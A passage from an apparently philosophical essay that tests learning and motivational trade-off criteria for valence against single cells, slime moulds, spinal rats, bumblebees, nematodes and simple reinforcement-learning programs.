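Learned behaviour, however, can be inflexible. *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla taught animals that a visual cue predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the visual cue. He then made the food less appealing to them, for instance by letting them eat their fill. They stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone, whose learned value no longer depended on whether they wanted the food.

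Requiring flexibility excludes very little by itself. The Braitenberg carts fail, since a given pattern of light always produces the same turn. But a thermostat with a switching band passes, because whether it heats a room at 20°C depends on which limit the room reached last. *E. coli* also passes, because it treats lactose differently when glucose, its preferred sugar, is available. Tomasik (2017) collects many such cases in *Cognitive Abilities of Unicellular Organisms* and quotes the philosopher Bryce Huebner's remark that bacteria seem to pass William James's test for a mind, which is to pursue fixed ends by varying means.

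The best of these cases is *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped pond cell that attaches itself by its foot inside a tube of mucus. The zoologist Jennings released particles of red dye at its mouth. The cell first bent to one side. When the dye kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia (the tiny hairs that draw in food), which threw the particles out. When that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute. When it came out and met the dye again, it skipped the first two steps and contracted at once. After several rounds of this, it broke loose and swam away. A later attempt to repeat the work failed, but Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that it used the wrong species, and that recent experiments with the right one have confirmed Jennings's findings.

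If the criterion requires flexible behaviour but not learning, the single-celled *Stentor* qualifies as having valenced states. One could object that *Stentor* has a fixed repertoire, and that experience determines which response comes next but never adds a new one, but this objection amounts to requiring learning.

### From habituation to unlimited associative learning

Gershman and colleagues define learning broadly, as any persistent and adaptive change in an organism's behaviour that results from its experience. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of learning, which the table lists roughly in order of how demanding they are.

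| Kind of learning | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a repeated, unimportant stimulus fades | A sea slug stops withdrawing its gill when something keeps touching it |
| Classical conditioning | A neutral stimulus comes to produce a response because it predicts something good or bad | A dog salivates at a bell that precedes food |
| Instrumental learning | An action becomes more or less common because of its outcome | A rat presses a lever that delivers food |
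| Unlimited associative learning | An open-ended range of new patterns and actions can acquire value | An animal learns to avoid a black-and-yellow buzzing thing with a particular smell |

The effect of requiring learning depends on how learning is defined. Lyon counts any change in behaviour caused by experience as learning, and so finds habituation even in the receptors that guide bacteria to food. On that definition, the requirement does not exclude *E. coli*.

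The last row comes from Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who spent two decades looking for a kind of learning that could mark the point in evolution at which consciousness appeared. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, give it five components:

1. Compound stimuli: the animal can learn about a pattern of features, such as a colour, a shape and a smell together.
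2. Novel stimuli: the pattern can be one that triggers no reflex and has no earlier association with anything good or bad.
3. Second-order conditioning: something the animal has learned about can serve as the basis for learning about something else, as the visual cue did for Rescorla's tone.
4. Trace conditioning: the animal can link a signal to an outcome that arrives after the signal has gone.
5. Rewritable values: the animal quickly revises the value of a stimulus or action when circumstances change.

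A more recent version by Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, merges the first two components and describes the fifth more fully. The fifth requires both learning and flexibility, since an animal must be able to learn that the same thing is good in one condition, bad in another and neutral in a third.

The argument for linking this ability to consciousness is based on the capacities it requires. An animal must bind features into one object to learn about a compound stimulus, hold on to information to learn across a gap in time, and distinguish the effects of its own movements from other events to learn from its actions. Birch and colleagues list eight such capacities, including selective attention and an evaluative system, and argue that most researchers would accept the whole set as sufficient for consciousness in a living organism. They do not claim that any of them is necessary.

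They chose such a demanding kind of learning because people can do the simpler kinds unconsciously. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites experiments in which people learned to fear images shown too briefly to notice. Birch and colleagues predict that the advanced components will disappear in such conditions. If a person never consciously sees a signal, trace conditioning should be impossible, though conditioning in which the signal and the outcome overlap may still work. If people managed all five components with stimuli they had not consciously perceived, that would seriously undermine the proposal.

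### Why learning might matter

Cold explains why a thermostat turns on the heating at a particular moment, but only the wishes of the person who wired it explain why cold switches on a boiler rather than a doorbell. If a system learned its response, how things turned out for that system explains why it responds that way. This is the best reason for requiring learning, because it offers a sense in which things go well or badly for the system itself, not just for its designer.

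The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of belief and action on this contrast in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He distinguished triggering causes, which start a process, from structuring causes, which explain why the trigger has that effect. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich 1989) illustrates the difference with a garage door that opens on warm days. The triggering cause is a metal strip bending in the heat and closing a circuit. The structuring cause is whatever led the owner to connect a thermostat to the door, perhaps a wish to cool the house, let the dog out or play a joke.

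Dretske's main example is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain indicates the light, in that it reliably occurs when the light is on. At first this state has nothing to do with the lever. As the rat collects rewards, the state gradually comes to cause pressing, and it does so because it indicates the light, since a state that occurred at random would not have coincided with the food. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reduces the theory to three conditions:

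1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Dretske says that when all three hold, the state represents the feature, and what it represents helps explain what the animal does. In the thermostat, the strip's correlation with temperature influenced only the engineer.

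Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. This is a good question because natural selection also favours connections for what they indicate, as it presumably did with the bacterium's receptors. Butlin mentions the simple answer that, without the learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, but he calls this answer unsatisfying. It would also be circular in the dispute over valence, because defenders of the broad criterion deny that such systems should be excluded. Butlin also suggests a better answer, that a learner gains some independence from the information built into it.

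Dretske's theory also falls short of a theory of valence because it explains how a state comes to represent a light but takes for granted that food is a reward. The rat must already be disposed to treat food as good, or it would learn nothing from getting it.

Mather denies that automatic choices involve affect. In her view, affect is present only when a choice is learned and used in later decisions, or when the response involves a set of actions in a complex situation. Cuttlefish illustrate the first case. When experimenters reliably served a preferred food in the evening, cuttlefish learned to refuse a less preferred one during the day. They ate the less preferred food when the evening meal came at random. Their daytime choice depended on what they had learned from earlier evenings, which a fixed reaction to the food could not explain.

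### Slime moulds on a bitter bridge

Habituation would satisfy the weakest learning requirement, and at least one organism without a nervous system clearly habituates. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) tested *Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould that is a single giant cell with many nuclei. Every day, each of 410 slime moulds had to crawl across a 13-millimetre bridge of agar gel to reach fresh food. The gel contained quinine for 140 of them and caffeine for 70, both of which repel slime moulds. The other 200 had plain gel.

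On the first day, slime moulds with a plain bridge moved onto it after about an hour and took about another hour to cross. Those with a quinine bridge waited two and a half hours and then took four hours to cross, reaching over with a very narrow strand. Those with a caffeine bridge waited almost five hours but then crossed at normal speed. Over the next four days both groups hesitated less and less, and the quinine group's crossing speed doubled.

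A tired or insensitive cell might behave the same way, so on the sixth day the researchers also tested each group with the other substance. Slime moulds used to quinine avoided caffeine as if they had never encountered a repellent, and the same was true of those used to caffeine when tested with quinine. After two days of plain bridges, the quinine group had recovered its full aversion and the caffeine group part of it.

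Habituation to one bitter substance did not carry over to the other, so Boisseau and colleagues suggest that the change happens in the sensors and not at any central level. The French national research agency CNRS reports in *Slime mould absorbs substances to memorise them* that slime moulds habituated to salt kept the absorbed salt inside them while dormant and could stay habituated for up to a month. The mechanism may therefore be even simpler, with the salt itself serving as the memory. If so, the slime mould's memory is hardly more impressive than the methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors, though it lasts far longer.

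A defender of the requirement can reasonably reply that habituation is the wrong kind of learning, because it only weakens an existing reaction. The slime mould has stopped reacting to quinine, but nothing new has become good or bad for it.

### The dispute over learning in single cells

In classical conditioning, something neutral acquires a value. In a series of experiments that began in 1952, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber reported this in *Paramecium aurelia*, a single-celled pond organism that feeds on bacteria. She repeatedly lowered a wire into a dish of paramecia for 15 seconds at a time, first coating it with bacteria on every third training trial. After training, more paramecia clung to a clean wire than before. Paramecia exposed only to a clean wire showed no such change, nor did untrained paramecia. Gelber later found that the effect could last 12 hours.

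Gelber's critics thought that the coated wire had left bacteria in the water and that the paramecia were gathering at this food rather than at the wire. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the dish between trials. Another team then replicated her result, but found that vigorous stirring just before a final test abolished the effect. Gershman and colleagues reply that stirring spreads the bacteria through the dish, so the wire no longer predicts food, and that animals also lose a conditioned response when the signal stops being informative. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* mentions another possibility, that the disturbance itself erased the learning. One sympathetic reviewer observed that even a well-trained rat might refuse to run its maze after being shaken.

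Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated conditioning, which seems too confident. Their explanation of the stirring result is possible, but leftover bacteria also explain it, without any learning. Moving trained paramecia to fresh water before the test would help decide between these explanations, because the paramecia would keep any memory but leave most of the bacteria behind.

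Other experiments are open to similar disputes. In 1979, researchers paired a vibration with an electric shock, and paramecia came to avoid the vibration. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that the shocks might just have made the cells generally more reactive. Gershman and colleagues count the experiment in favour of learning, since the effect did not appear when the vibration and the shock were unrelated. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues, 2019) reported conditioning in amoebae, and *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues, 2021) extended the claim to several species.

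The requirement is still open to objection even if all these reports are wrong. *Molecular circuits* points out that networks of chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, including the kind that underlies associative learning. A biologist might therefore build such a circuit into a cell that lacked one. If *E. coli* were modified in this way and began to swim towards a chemical that had twice preceded serine, people who deny that it enjoys serine would probably not change their minds.

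### Spinal cords that learn without a brain

Part of a rat's spinal cord can learn instrumentally without any contact with the brain. In instrumental learning, the outcome of an action changes the action, which looks even more like acting on likes and dislikes. In *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998) studied rats whose spinal cords they had cut. A later review, *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2012), describes the method in detail. Each rat rested in a tube with its hind legs hanging free and an electrode taped to one paw. Whenever that leg dropped far enough for the electrode to touch a salt solution, it completed a circuit that shocked the leg muscle and made the leg bend upwards.

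The researchers linked each of these "master" rats to a "yoked" rat, which got the same shocks at the same moments whatever its own leg was doing. Earlier scientists had used a similar design and found that the masters' legs spent less time in the solution than the yoked rats' legs. Russell Church showed that this difference did not require learning, because a purely mechanical pair of legs would produce it too. Each time the master's leg falls, a shock lifts it, whereas a yoked rat's leg may lie in the solution until the master next triggers a shock.

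Grau and his co-workers therefore measured how long each upward bend, or flexion, lasted. For every minute of a 30-minute session they calculated:

average flexion = (60 − seconds in the solution) ÷ (number of flexions + 1)

For example, a leg that spends 12 seconds in the solution and bends 23 times scores 48 ÷ 24, or 2 seconds. If it later spends only 3 seconds there and bends 5 times, it scores 57 ÷ 6, or 9.5 seconds. Purely mechanical legs would not show such an increase. The master rats' scores rose as they held their legs up for longer and longer, while the yoked rats' scores did not.

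In a second experiment, all the rats could control the shocks. The former masters relearned the response faster than before, but the yoked rats failed to learn it at all, although their legs kept bending, with the same consequences. The result resembles learned helplessness, in which animals that have received uncontrollable shocks later fail to avoid shocks they could control. When a third experiment delayed the start and end of each shock by a tenth of a second, the rats no longer learned. A fourth showed that the start of the shock mattered more than its end, so the cord was in effect learning from punishment for lowering the leg rather than from the relief of raising it.

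Grau and colleagues state that rats in such experiments feel no pain, because the fibres that would carry the signal to the brain have been cut. Someone could answer, as Tomasik does about unconscious parts of the brain, that the cord might feel pain "to itself". But without independent evidence that the cord feels anything, the experiments suggest that a system can learn from outcomes it does not feel. If so, instrumental learning is not enough for felt valence, though the cord might still have functional valence.

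The spinal cord's learning is narrow, however. Grau and colleagues could not use the same shock to train the leg to extend instead of bend, nor could they train a given movement with a variety of rewards. They think the leg's position may work like Pavlov's bell, predicting the shock and so triggering an existing reflex. They reserve "operant" for more open-ended learning, in which many different outcomes can control many different actions. Requiring operant learning would exclude the spinal cord, but a computer program can still meet that requirement.

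### A program built to pass

The two-button program satisfies a learning requirement because its Q-learning update was written to change its choices in response to rewards. With a small addition, it also becomes flexible and meets Dretske's conditions. Suppose the left button yields +1 and the right −1 when a lamp is on, and the rewards are reversed when it is off. The program now stores four values, one for each button in each condition. With a learning rate of 0.5, three presses of each button in each condition give the left button a value of 0.875 when the lamp is on and −0.875 when it is off.

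The program has now learned to treat the same button differently in different contexts. It has an internal state that correlates with the lamp, and this state came to control its choices because of that correlation, so the program does everything that Dretske's rat does. It can also reverse a learned preference. If the rewards for the lit condition are swapped, four more presses of the left button lower that button's value from 0.875 to about −0.883. This is below the right button's value, so the program switches to the right button even if it has not tried it in the meantime.

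Butlin thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. He applies them to AlexNet, an image classifier trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. A pattern of activity that correlates with pandas comes to produce the label "panda" because of that correlation, so AlexNet qualifies as an agent, though it pursues no goal. Butlin adds the condition that a system must produce its outputs because they contribute to success over a whole series of interactions, for example by opening the way to later rewards. AlexNet fails this condition because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A Q-learning program meets it because the program learns to favour actions that lead to rewards several steps later. Butlin, who is discussing agency and not valence, regards this result as correct, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped to exclude the program.

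Unlimited associative learning is a harder test for such a small program. The program stores a separate number for every situation, so a new combination of familiar features starts with no learned value. It also stores only how much reward followed each action, not what the reward was. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food can stop pressing once it no longer wants the food, without trying the lever again. The program has to press again and receive less reward before its numbers change.

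Engineers can remove these limits one at a time. Butlin describes DQN, which combined Q-learning with a large neural network and reached human-level scores on Atari games from screen pixels. It could therefore already handle complex patterns that were new to it. A memory would let such a program link signals to later outcomes, and a model of its actions' consequences would let it revise the value of those actions in advance.

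Birch and colleagues anticipate the objection that a machine might have unlimited associative learning without being conscious. They compare such a machine to a computer virus, which copies itself without being alive but could never have existed without living programmers. Likewise, they say, the machine would have its ability only because conscious beings designed it. This defends their evolutionary claim that the ability could not have arisen in the first place without consciousness, but it doesn't help anyone determine whether a particular program has valence. Birch and colleagues also limit their claim to living organisms, so anyone who used their test to exclude machines would in practice be back to excluding them for not being alive.

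### Pleasures and pains that nobody learned

A learning requirement must also include the creatures that do have valence. Within hours of birth, babies relax and suck when they taste something sweet, and grimace and gape at something bitter, though they have had little chance to learn which tastes go with food and which with poison. These expressions do not prove that the babies feel anything, since even infants born without most of the cerebral hemispheres make similar faces. But if a healthy newborn does enjoy sugar, its enjoyment does not depend on having learned about sugar.

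Pain is a stronger example. A child's first burn hurts before the child has learned anything from it, and the child avoids the stove afterwards because the burn hurt. Mather notes that people who cannot feel pain tend to die young, which makes sense if pain alerts people to harm and helps them learn to avoid it. She also notes that the signals behind pain fade little with repetition, so a test based on habituation would count against one of the clearest examples of negative valence.

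Even octopuses, Mather's own subject, have a food preference that learning does not seem to explain. In one study they chose crabs over clams by four to one, although crabs took more energy to prepare and provided less. Early experience does not alter the preference. Mather counts it as positive valence, though it does not fit the first half of her condition, which concerns learned choices. It may fit the second half, since finding, catching and opening a crab takes a set of actions in a complex situation. But then the preference would qualify because octopuses pursue crabs flexibly, and the preference itself would still be unlearned.

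More generally, some valence must exist before learning starts. Gershman and colleagues define classical conditioning as a process in which a neutral stimulus comes to predict something that is already attractive or aversive. Rescorla's tone got its value from the visual cue, which got its value from the food. If the food's value also had to be learned, that learning would have required something else that was already good or bad, and so on without end.

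Requiring the most advanced kind of learning risks chauvinism. Birch and colleagues conjecture that most vertebrates have unlimited associative learning, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. Researchers have found its components separately, but Birch and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested them all together, even in rats. They tentatively exclude slugs and snails, segmented worms and nematodes, but pond snails are capable of second-order conditioning with simple tastes, and researchers have tested few of these species thoroughly.

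Adult fruit flies can do second-order conditioning with smells, but *Cognitive limits of larval Drosophila* found no evidence of it in larvae. The researchers paired one odour with sugar three times, then presented it once together with a second odour. The larvae came to prefer the second odour, but so did control larvae that had never had the chance to connect the first odour with sugar. If this result held up and unlimited associative learning were necessary for valence, a fly might acquire valence only as an adult. A single pairing of the two odours is a weak test of whether larvae can do second-order conditioning, but the example shows that judgements about valence would depend heavily on details of training that have no obvious connection with whether a larva can suffer.

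### Learned states and creatures that can learn

The examples of sugar and burns refute the claim that a state has valence only if the creature learned it, but not the claim that a state has valence only if the creature can learn. A newborn's liking for sweetness is innate, but the newborn can learn, and so can the octopus that has always preferred crab. The second claim also avoids the regress, because it allows a learner to start with some built-in likes and dislikes.

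The learning requirement still needs a generous reading. If a drug blocked every form of learning in a patient for an hour, a burn during that hour would presumably hurt as much as ever. Similarly, if someone sets the program's learning rate to zero, its stored values stop changing, but it makes its next choice by comparing the same numbers in the same way as before. It would be strange if that setting determined whether the program's current state was good or bad for it. The ability to learn therefore does not seem to be part of what gives a present state its valence. At most, creatures that have valence belong to kinds that can normally learn.

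That version is compatible with unlearned pleasures and pains. It excludes the thermostat and the carts. It also excludes *E. coli*, as biologists currently understand it, if learning means at least conditioning. It does not exclude the two-button program, and it excludes the isolated spinal cord only if the learning must be operant.

Requiring more learning would exclude bacteria, but it would also exclude some animals on weak evidence. Birch and colleagues avoid this problem by treating unlimited associative learning only as a positive marker. Showing all its components is strong evidence that an animal is conscious, but an animal that fails a test may still be conscious in a way that the test does not detect. The marker therefore cannot be used to prove that bacteria feel nothing, and a fruit-fly larva's failure to connect two smells does not show that it lacks consciousness.

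## Requiring trade-offs between competing goals

Besides learning, another popular requirement is that a creature make trade-offs when its motives conflict. For example, an animal might cross hot ground to reach a large meal but not a small one, so that how strongly it avoids the heat depends on the size of the meal. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, call this a motivational trade-off, a flexible decision that takes several conflicting motives into account. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, include trade-offs among eight criteria for judging whether crabs, lobsters and their relatives are sentient.

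The requirement looks promising because it excludes thermostats. A thermostat's only goal is to keep a room near 20°C, so it has no other goal to weigh against that one. Whether the requirement also excludes the other simple systems depends on what counts as weighing goals against each other.

### Balances that natural selection strikes in advance

Many trade-offs in nature involve no decision. A heavy shell protects an animal but slows it down, and natural selection settles how heavy the shell should be. Natural selection can settle trade-offs in behaviour too. Brown and Birch's example is the parasitoid wasp, which lays its eggs in other insects such as caterpillars or aphids. At some point the wasp has to leave one patch of hosts and look for another. If it leaves too early, it misses good hosts, and if it leaves too late, it loses time it could have spent in a better patch.

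A wasp could in principle decide when to leave a patch by feeling, with an urge to move on that grows faster in a poor patch. Some species seem instead to follow a fixed rule, in which the chance of leaving per minute depends on how many hosts the wasp has met there. Suppose the chance is 0.2 a minute where hosts are scarce and 0.05 a minute where they are plentiful. The average stay is one divided by the chance of leaving, so the wasp stays about 5 minutes in the poor patch and 20 in the rich one. An ecologist who had added up the costs and benefits might recommend much the same, but a wasp following this rule never compares its current patch with the prospect of another. The rule works because natural selection favoured wasps whose rule suited the places where they lived.

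In a motivational trade-off, by contrast, the animal itself balances competing goals when it chooses. Brown and Birch count behaviour as a trade-off only if its immediate causes include a process that represents the options and weighs them. In such cases, they think it more reasonable to suppose that feeling helps resolve the conflict.

The word "motivational" can make the test circular, though. If a motive is by definition something that makes its owner want or dislike things, researchers have to know that a creature has valence before they can apply the test. If a motive is any internal state that pushes behaviour in one direction, researchers can use the test, but quite simple controllers also have motives. In practice, experimenters rely on the second definition, since they observe that behaviour shifts when they change the reward or the harm.

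### Pleasure as a common currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac offered a reason to think that these choices involve feeling. An animal has to choose between eating, drinking, resting and keeping warm, but no natural unit relates a gram of food to a degree of cold. Cabanac (1992) proposed in *Pleasure the common currency* that pleasure is the unit. On this view, a rat feeding in the cold finds the cold unpleasant and the food pleasant, and it keeps eating as long as the experience is pleasant on balance. The animal doesn't need a separate rule for each pair of needs, because it can do whatever is most pleasant.

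*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) defines a common currency as a single continuous scale that represents how good or bad each alternative is overall, finely enough to show the size of the values or of the differences between them. The paper contrasts using such a scale with giving a fixed response to a given situation, repeating whatever one has done most often out of habit, and using a ranking that records which option is better but not by how much.

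Rankings alone cannot produce a trade-off that depends on how much the options differ. Suppose a hot feeder offers more sugar than a cool one. The hot feeder ranks first for sugar and last for comfort whether it offers slightly more sugar or far more, so a system that used only the rankings would make the same choice in both cases. An animal that tolerates the heat only when the hot feeder offers far more sugar must somehow register the size of the difference.

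Cabanac and his colleagues also cited evidence from the brain. Electrical stimulation of certain sites acts as a reward but, unlike food or water, does not produce satiety. That suggests a signal for reward in general rather than for satisfying one particular need.

However, a general reward signal need not be pleasure. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, finds the idea of a single scale in several behavioural, cognitive and neural sciences. He also finds that researchers differ widely on what the scale measures, with pleasure and pain being one of several proposals.

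Cabanac's way of measuring pleasure makes his proposal hard to test in animals. He asks people to rate their pleasure, but he infers an animal's pleasure from what it chooses. If pleasure is measured by choice, an animal chooses what is most pleasant by definition, and no experiment on its choices could count against the proposal.

People's ratings provide a more independent check. In *Decision making*, Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007) asked participants to read short descriptions of political and social problems, each followed by a possible decision, and to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they were to read. The participants then chose between the same decisions in a multiple-choice questionnaire. They tended to choose the ones they had rated as pleasant, though this tendency was weaker among those who answered at leisure than among those who answered quickly. When asked for the most rational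 answers, participants still chose pleasant ones, but these were less pleasant than their spontaneous choices.

Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac conclude that people decide mainly by pleasure. But someone who approves of a policy will probably enjoy reading about it, so the approval could explain both the pleasure rating and the choice. A preference between policies is also little evidence of how a rat weighs cold against thirst.

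### Rats in cold tunnels

In an early experiment, Cabanac and a colleague made rats go through a cold tunnel to reach their food. The rats responded by eating larger meals less often. An animal that replaces twelve small meals with four meals three times the size gets the same amount of food with a third as many trips through the cold.

In a later experiment, published in 1998, Márta Balaskó and Cabanac varied both sides of the conflict. They deprived rats of water, then let them choose how much to drink from a supply they could reach only through a tunnel. The experimenters changed the temperature of the tunnel and the amount of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in the liquid. The rats drank more with each small rise in temperature or sweetness.

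The amount a rat drank varied smoothly with temperature and sweetness, and Balaskó and Cabanac could use this relationship to predict how much it would drink at a combination they had not tried. In the cold tunnel, each increase in sweetness made up for some additional cold. A cruder mechanism could also respond to both factors, but without this smooth trade-off. For example, a rat might ignore sweetness altogether once the tunnel fell below a certain temperature. Studies from decades earlier had found roughly that pattern when electric shocks interfered with eating.

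Cabanac's group extended the approach to reptiles. Balasko and Cabanac (1998), in *Behavior of juvenile lizards (Iguana iguana) in a conflict*, gave young iguanas a warm refuge with ordinary food and put more palatable lettuce out in the cold. Other experiments have looked for similar trade-offs in goldfish and trout, which had to accept electric shocks to feed.

A smooth surface is good evidence that the animal combines two quantities, but many kinds of mechanism could produce the same surface, so it doesn't show that the animal combines them by feeling them.

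### Hermit crabs that give up their shells

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and move when they find a better one. Robert Elwood and his colleagues used this habit in their research. A crab's choice of shell depends on the shell's weight, size, fit and colour, on how tired the crab is, and on how well a rival is likely to fight for the shell. It also depends on which predators are nearby, since a shell that resists crushing may not be the best defence against a predator that peels shells open. A crab can judge a shell by sight, by touch or from memory.

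Elwood's group gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The higher the voltage, the more likely a crab was to leave at once. It took a higher voltage to drive crabs out if they were in a kind of shell they preferred or if the water carried the odour of a predator. If leaving were a reflex triggered at a fixed voltage, it would not depend on the quality of the shell or on danger outside.

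After a shock, the crabs also tended the affected part of the body and investigated the shell. For 24 hours afterwards, they were more likely to inspect other shells and move into them. The trade-off itself doesn't require this lasting change, and the change makes it less likely that the shock merely triggered a fixed response.

### Bumblebees choosing between heat and sugar

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) investigated whether an insect could make such a choice from memory. They tested 41 foraging bumblebees from eight colonies, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sucrose solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. A different colour marked each pair, and the researchers swapped the colours between bees.

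Each bee first made five to ten visits to the arena with every feeder at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, the researchers heated the 40% pair to 55°C, which bees find aversive, and let the bee forage again. They counted how often it fed from each pair.

When all four feeders held 40% sucrose, the bees took half their feeds from the heatable pair while it was cool and 30% once it was hot. So they avoided the heat, though Brown and Birch overstate this when they write that the bees "overwhelmingly" chose the cooler feeders. The weaker the sucrose in the other pair, the more the bees fed from the hot feeders. The concentration in the other pair also affected the bees' choices at room temperature, but it made a greater difference when the 40% feeders were hot.

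That last comparison establishes the trade-off, but it is statistically rather weak. It used 32 bees, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the heat had no such effect. All the bees also went through the unheated stage first, so experience or fatigue may have changed their behaviour in the second stage. But this was true of every group, so it is unlikely to explain the differences between groups.

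The bees apparently relied on what they had learned. A bee cannot tell how strong an unscented sucrose solution is without tasting it. On their first visit, the bees landed on a feeder and left without feeding an average of 2.45 times. By the last visit, the average had fallen to 1.09. Gibbons and colleagues infer that the bees had learned to recognise the feeders by colour or position, and that the trade-off therefore takes place in the brain and not in the sensory nerves. In a follow-up, ten bees landed in the same pattern when all the feeders were empty.

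The experiment refutes the old view of insects as reflex machines. The favourite example of that view is the digger wasp, which supposedly repeats the same routine at the mouth of its nest for as long as an experimenter keeps moving its prey. Brown and Birch note that even digger wasps are more flexible than this story suggests. Someone who doubts that bees feel pain now has to say that their brains weigh heat against sugar in a way that doesn't indicate pain. Gibbons and colleagues call their result consistent with pain but not a formal proof of it.

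### The same choice in bacteria, slime moulds and worms

Organisms far simpler than bees also adjust their response to one stimulus according to another. In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent together. The bacteria responded to whichever was present at the more effective concentration, so a strong attractant could draw them towards a weak repellent.

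The two effects meet in the activity of CheA, the enzyme that makes the cell tumble. In the simplified model of the pathway, that activity depends on *g*, the rate at which the attractant signal rises. With a repellent present as well, *g* becomes a difference:

*g* = (rate of rise of the attractant signal) − (rate of rise of the repellent signal)

If the attractant signal rises by 3 units a second and the repellent signal by 2, the cell behaves as if the attractant alone were rising by 1. Its runs get longer and it drifts towards both chemicals. If the repellent signal rises by 4 instead, the difference is −1 and the cell tumbles more often. Real cells do not add up the signals this exactly, but they do weigh them against each other as they arrive, which distinguishes their behaviour from the wasp's rule. Evolution fixed how much each chemical counts, but the outcome depends on what the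 cell meets at the time.

In 2010, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found that the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* makes a comparable choice. Light harms this organism, and it normally keeps to the shade. When offered a lit and a dark patch of food, it chose the dark patch if the food was equally good, but moved into the light if the food there was sufficiently richer.

Unlike these organisms, the nematode *C. elegans* has a nervous system, and researchers have traced the circuit behind its choice. They put a harmful barrier of copper ions or concentrated fructose between the worm and a source of diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually indicates food. The worm is more likely to cross when the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or it has not eaten for a few hours. Earlier encounters with harmful stimuli and disease-causing bacteria also affect its choice.

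The worm's nervous system has 302 neurons, and some of these decisions need only three. One pair of sensory neurons, called AWA, detects diacetyl and promotes moving forward. Another pair, ASH, detects fructose and promotes turning back. Their signals converge on a neuron further along, and the worm's direction depends on the weighted sum of those signals.

Hunger reduces the weight given to the barrier. In a well-fed worm, a feedback loop between ASH and a neuron called RIM uses the chemical tyramine to strengthen the signal from ASH. Lack of food suppresses this loop. Suppose the smell contributes 3 units in favour of going forward and the barrier 2 units against, and that the loop doubles the barrier's contribution. The fed worm gets 3 − 4 = −1 and turns back, while the hungry worm gets 3 − 2 = +1 and crosses. The only change is that one signal is weaker, so the worm need not reason that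 it is hungry enough to take the risk.

Some researchers take this to show that trade-offs do not require consciousness. Others count the trade-offs as evidence that worms feel pain. One team found that *C. elegans* speeds up and ignores food for a while after an electric shock, and interpreted this as a fear-like emotion. Brown and Birch do not reject the test just because the worm passes it, since nobody knows for certain that worms feel nothing. They think the circuit is a better reason for doubt than the worm's small size.

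### A trade-off from one subtraction

A computer program can make the bees' choice with a single line of arithmetic. It gives each feeder a score and goes to the feeder with the highest:

score = sugar − heat

Suppose the cool feeder always has 2 units of sugar and no heat, which gives it a score of 2. The hot feeder has 3 units of heat.

| Sugar at the hot feeder | Its score | Score of the cool feeder | Choice |
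|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 | Cool |
| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 | Either |
| 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 2 | Hot |

The program avoids the hot feeder when it has 4 units of sugar and chooses it when it has 6. Each extra unit of heat raises the amount of sugar needed by one unit, so if the heat rises to 4, the program chooses the hot feeder only if it has more than 6 units of sugar. This is a graded trade-off on a single scale that records amounts, so it satisfies the strict definition of a common currency. A ranking would not have been enough, because the hot feeder has more sugar and more heat than the cool one in every row.

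The bees' choices also shifted gradually, whereas the program switches from never choosing the hot feeder to always choosing it. Adding some randomness to the program removes this difference. One standard rule sets the chance of choosing the hot feeder to 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* is the hot feeder's score minus the cool feeder's. The chance is then 27% with 4 units of sugar, 50% with 5 and 73% with 6. To imitate hunger, a programmer could reduce the weight given to heat as the time since the last meal increases.

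Requiring that the choice come from memory does not help either, because the two-button learning program can meet that requirement too. One button can stand for "pink feeder" and the other for "yellow feeder", with sugar minus heat as the reward. If pink yields 4 − 3 = 1 and yellow yields 2, then after three visits to each, with a learning rate of 0.5, the stored values are 0.875 and 1.75, and the program favours yellow. If the pink feeder has 6 units of sugar instead of 4, its stored value after three visits is 2.625 and the program favours pink. Because the program chooses by stored value, it would pick the pink feeder on its next trip even if someone had emptied that feeder.

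Even a Braitenberg vehicle can make trade-offs. In vehicle 3c, which charges at light bulbs and turns away from heat, both kinds of sensor act on the same two wheels, so the cart's turning depends on:

*k* × (light on the left − light on the right) − *h* × (heat on the left − heat on the right)

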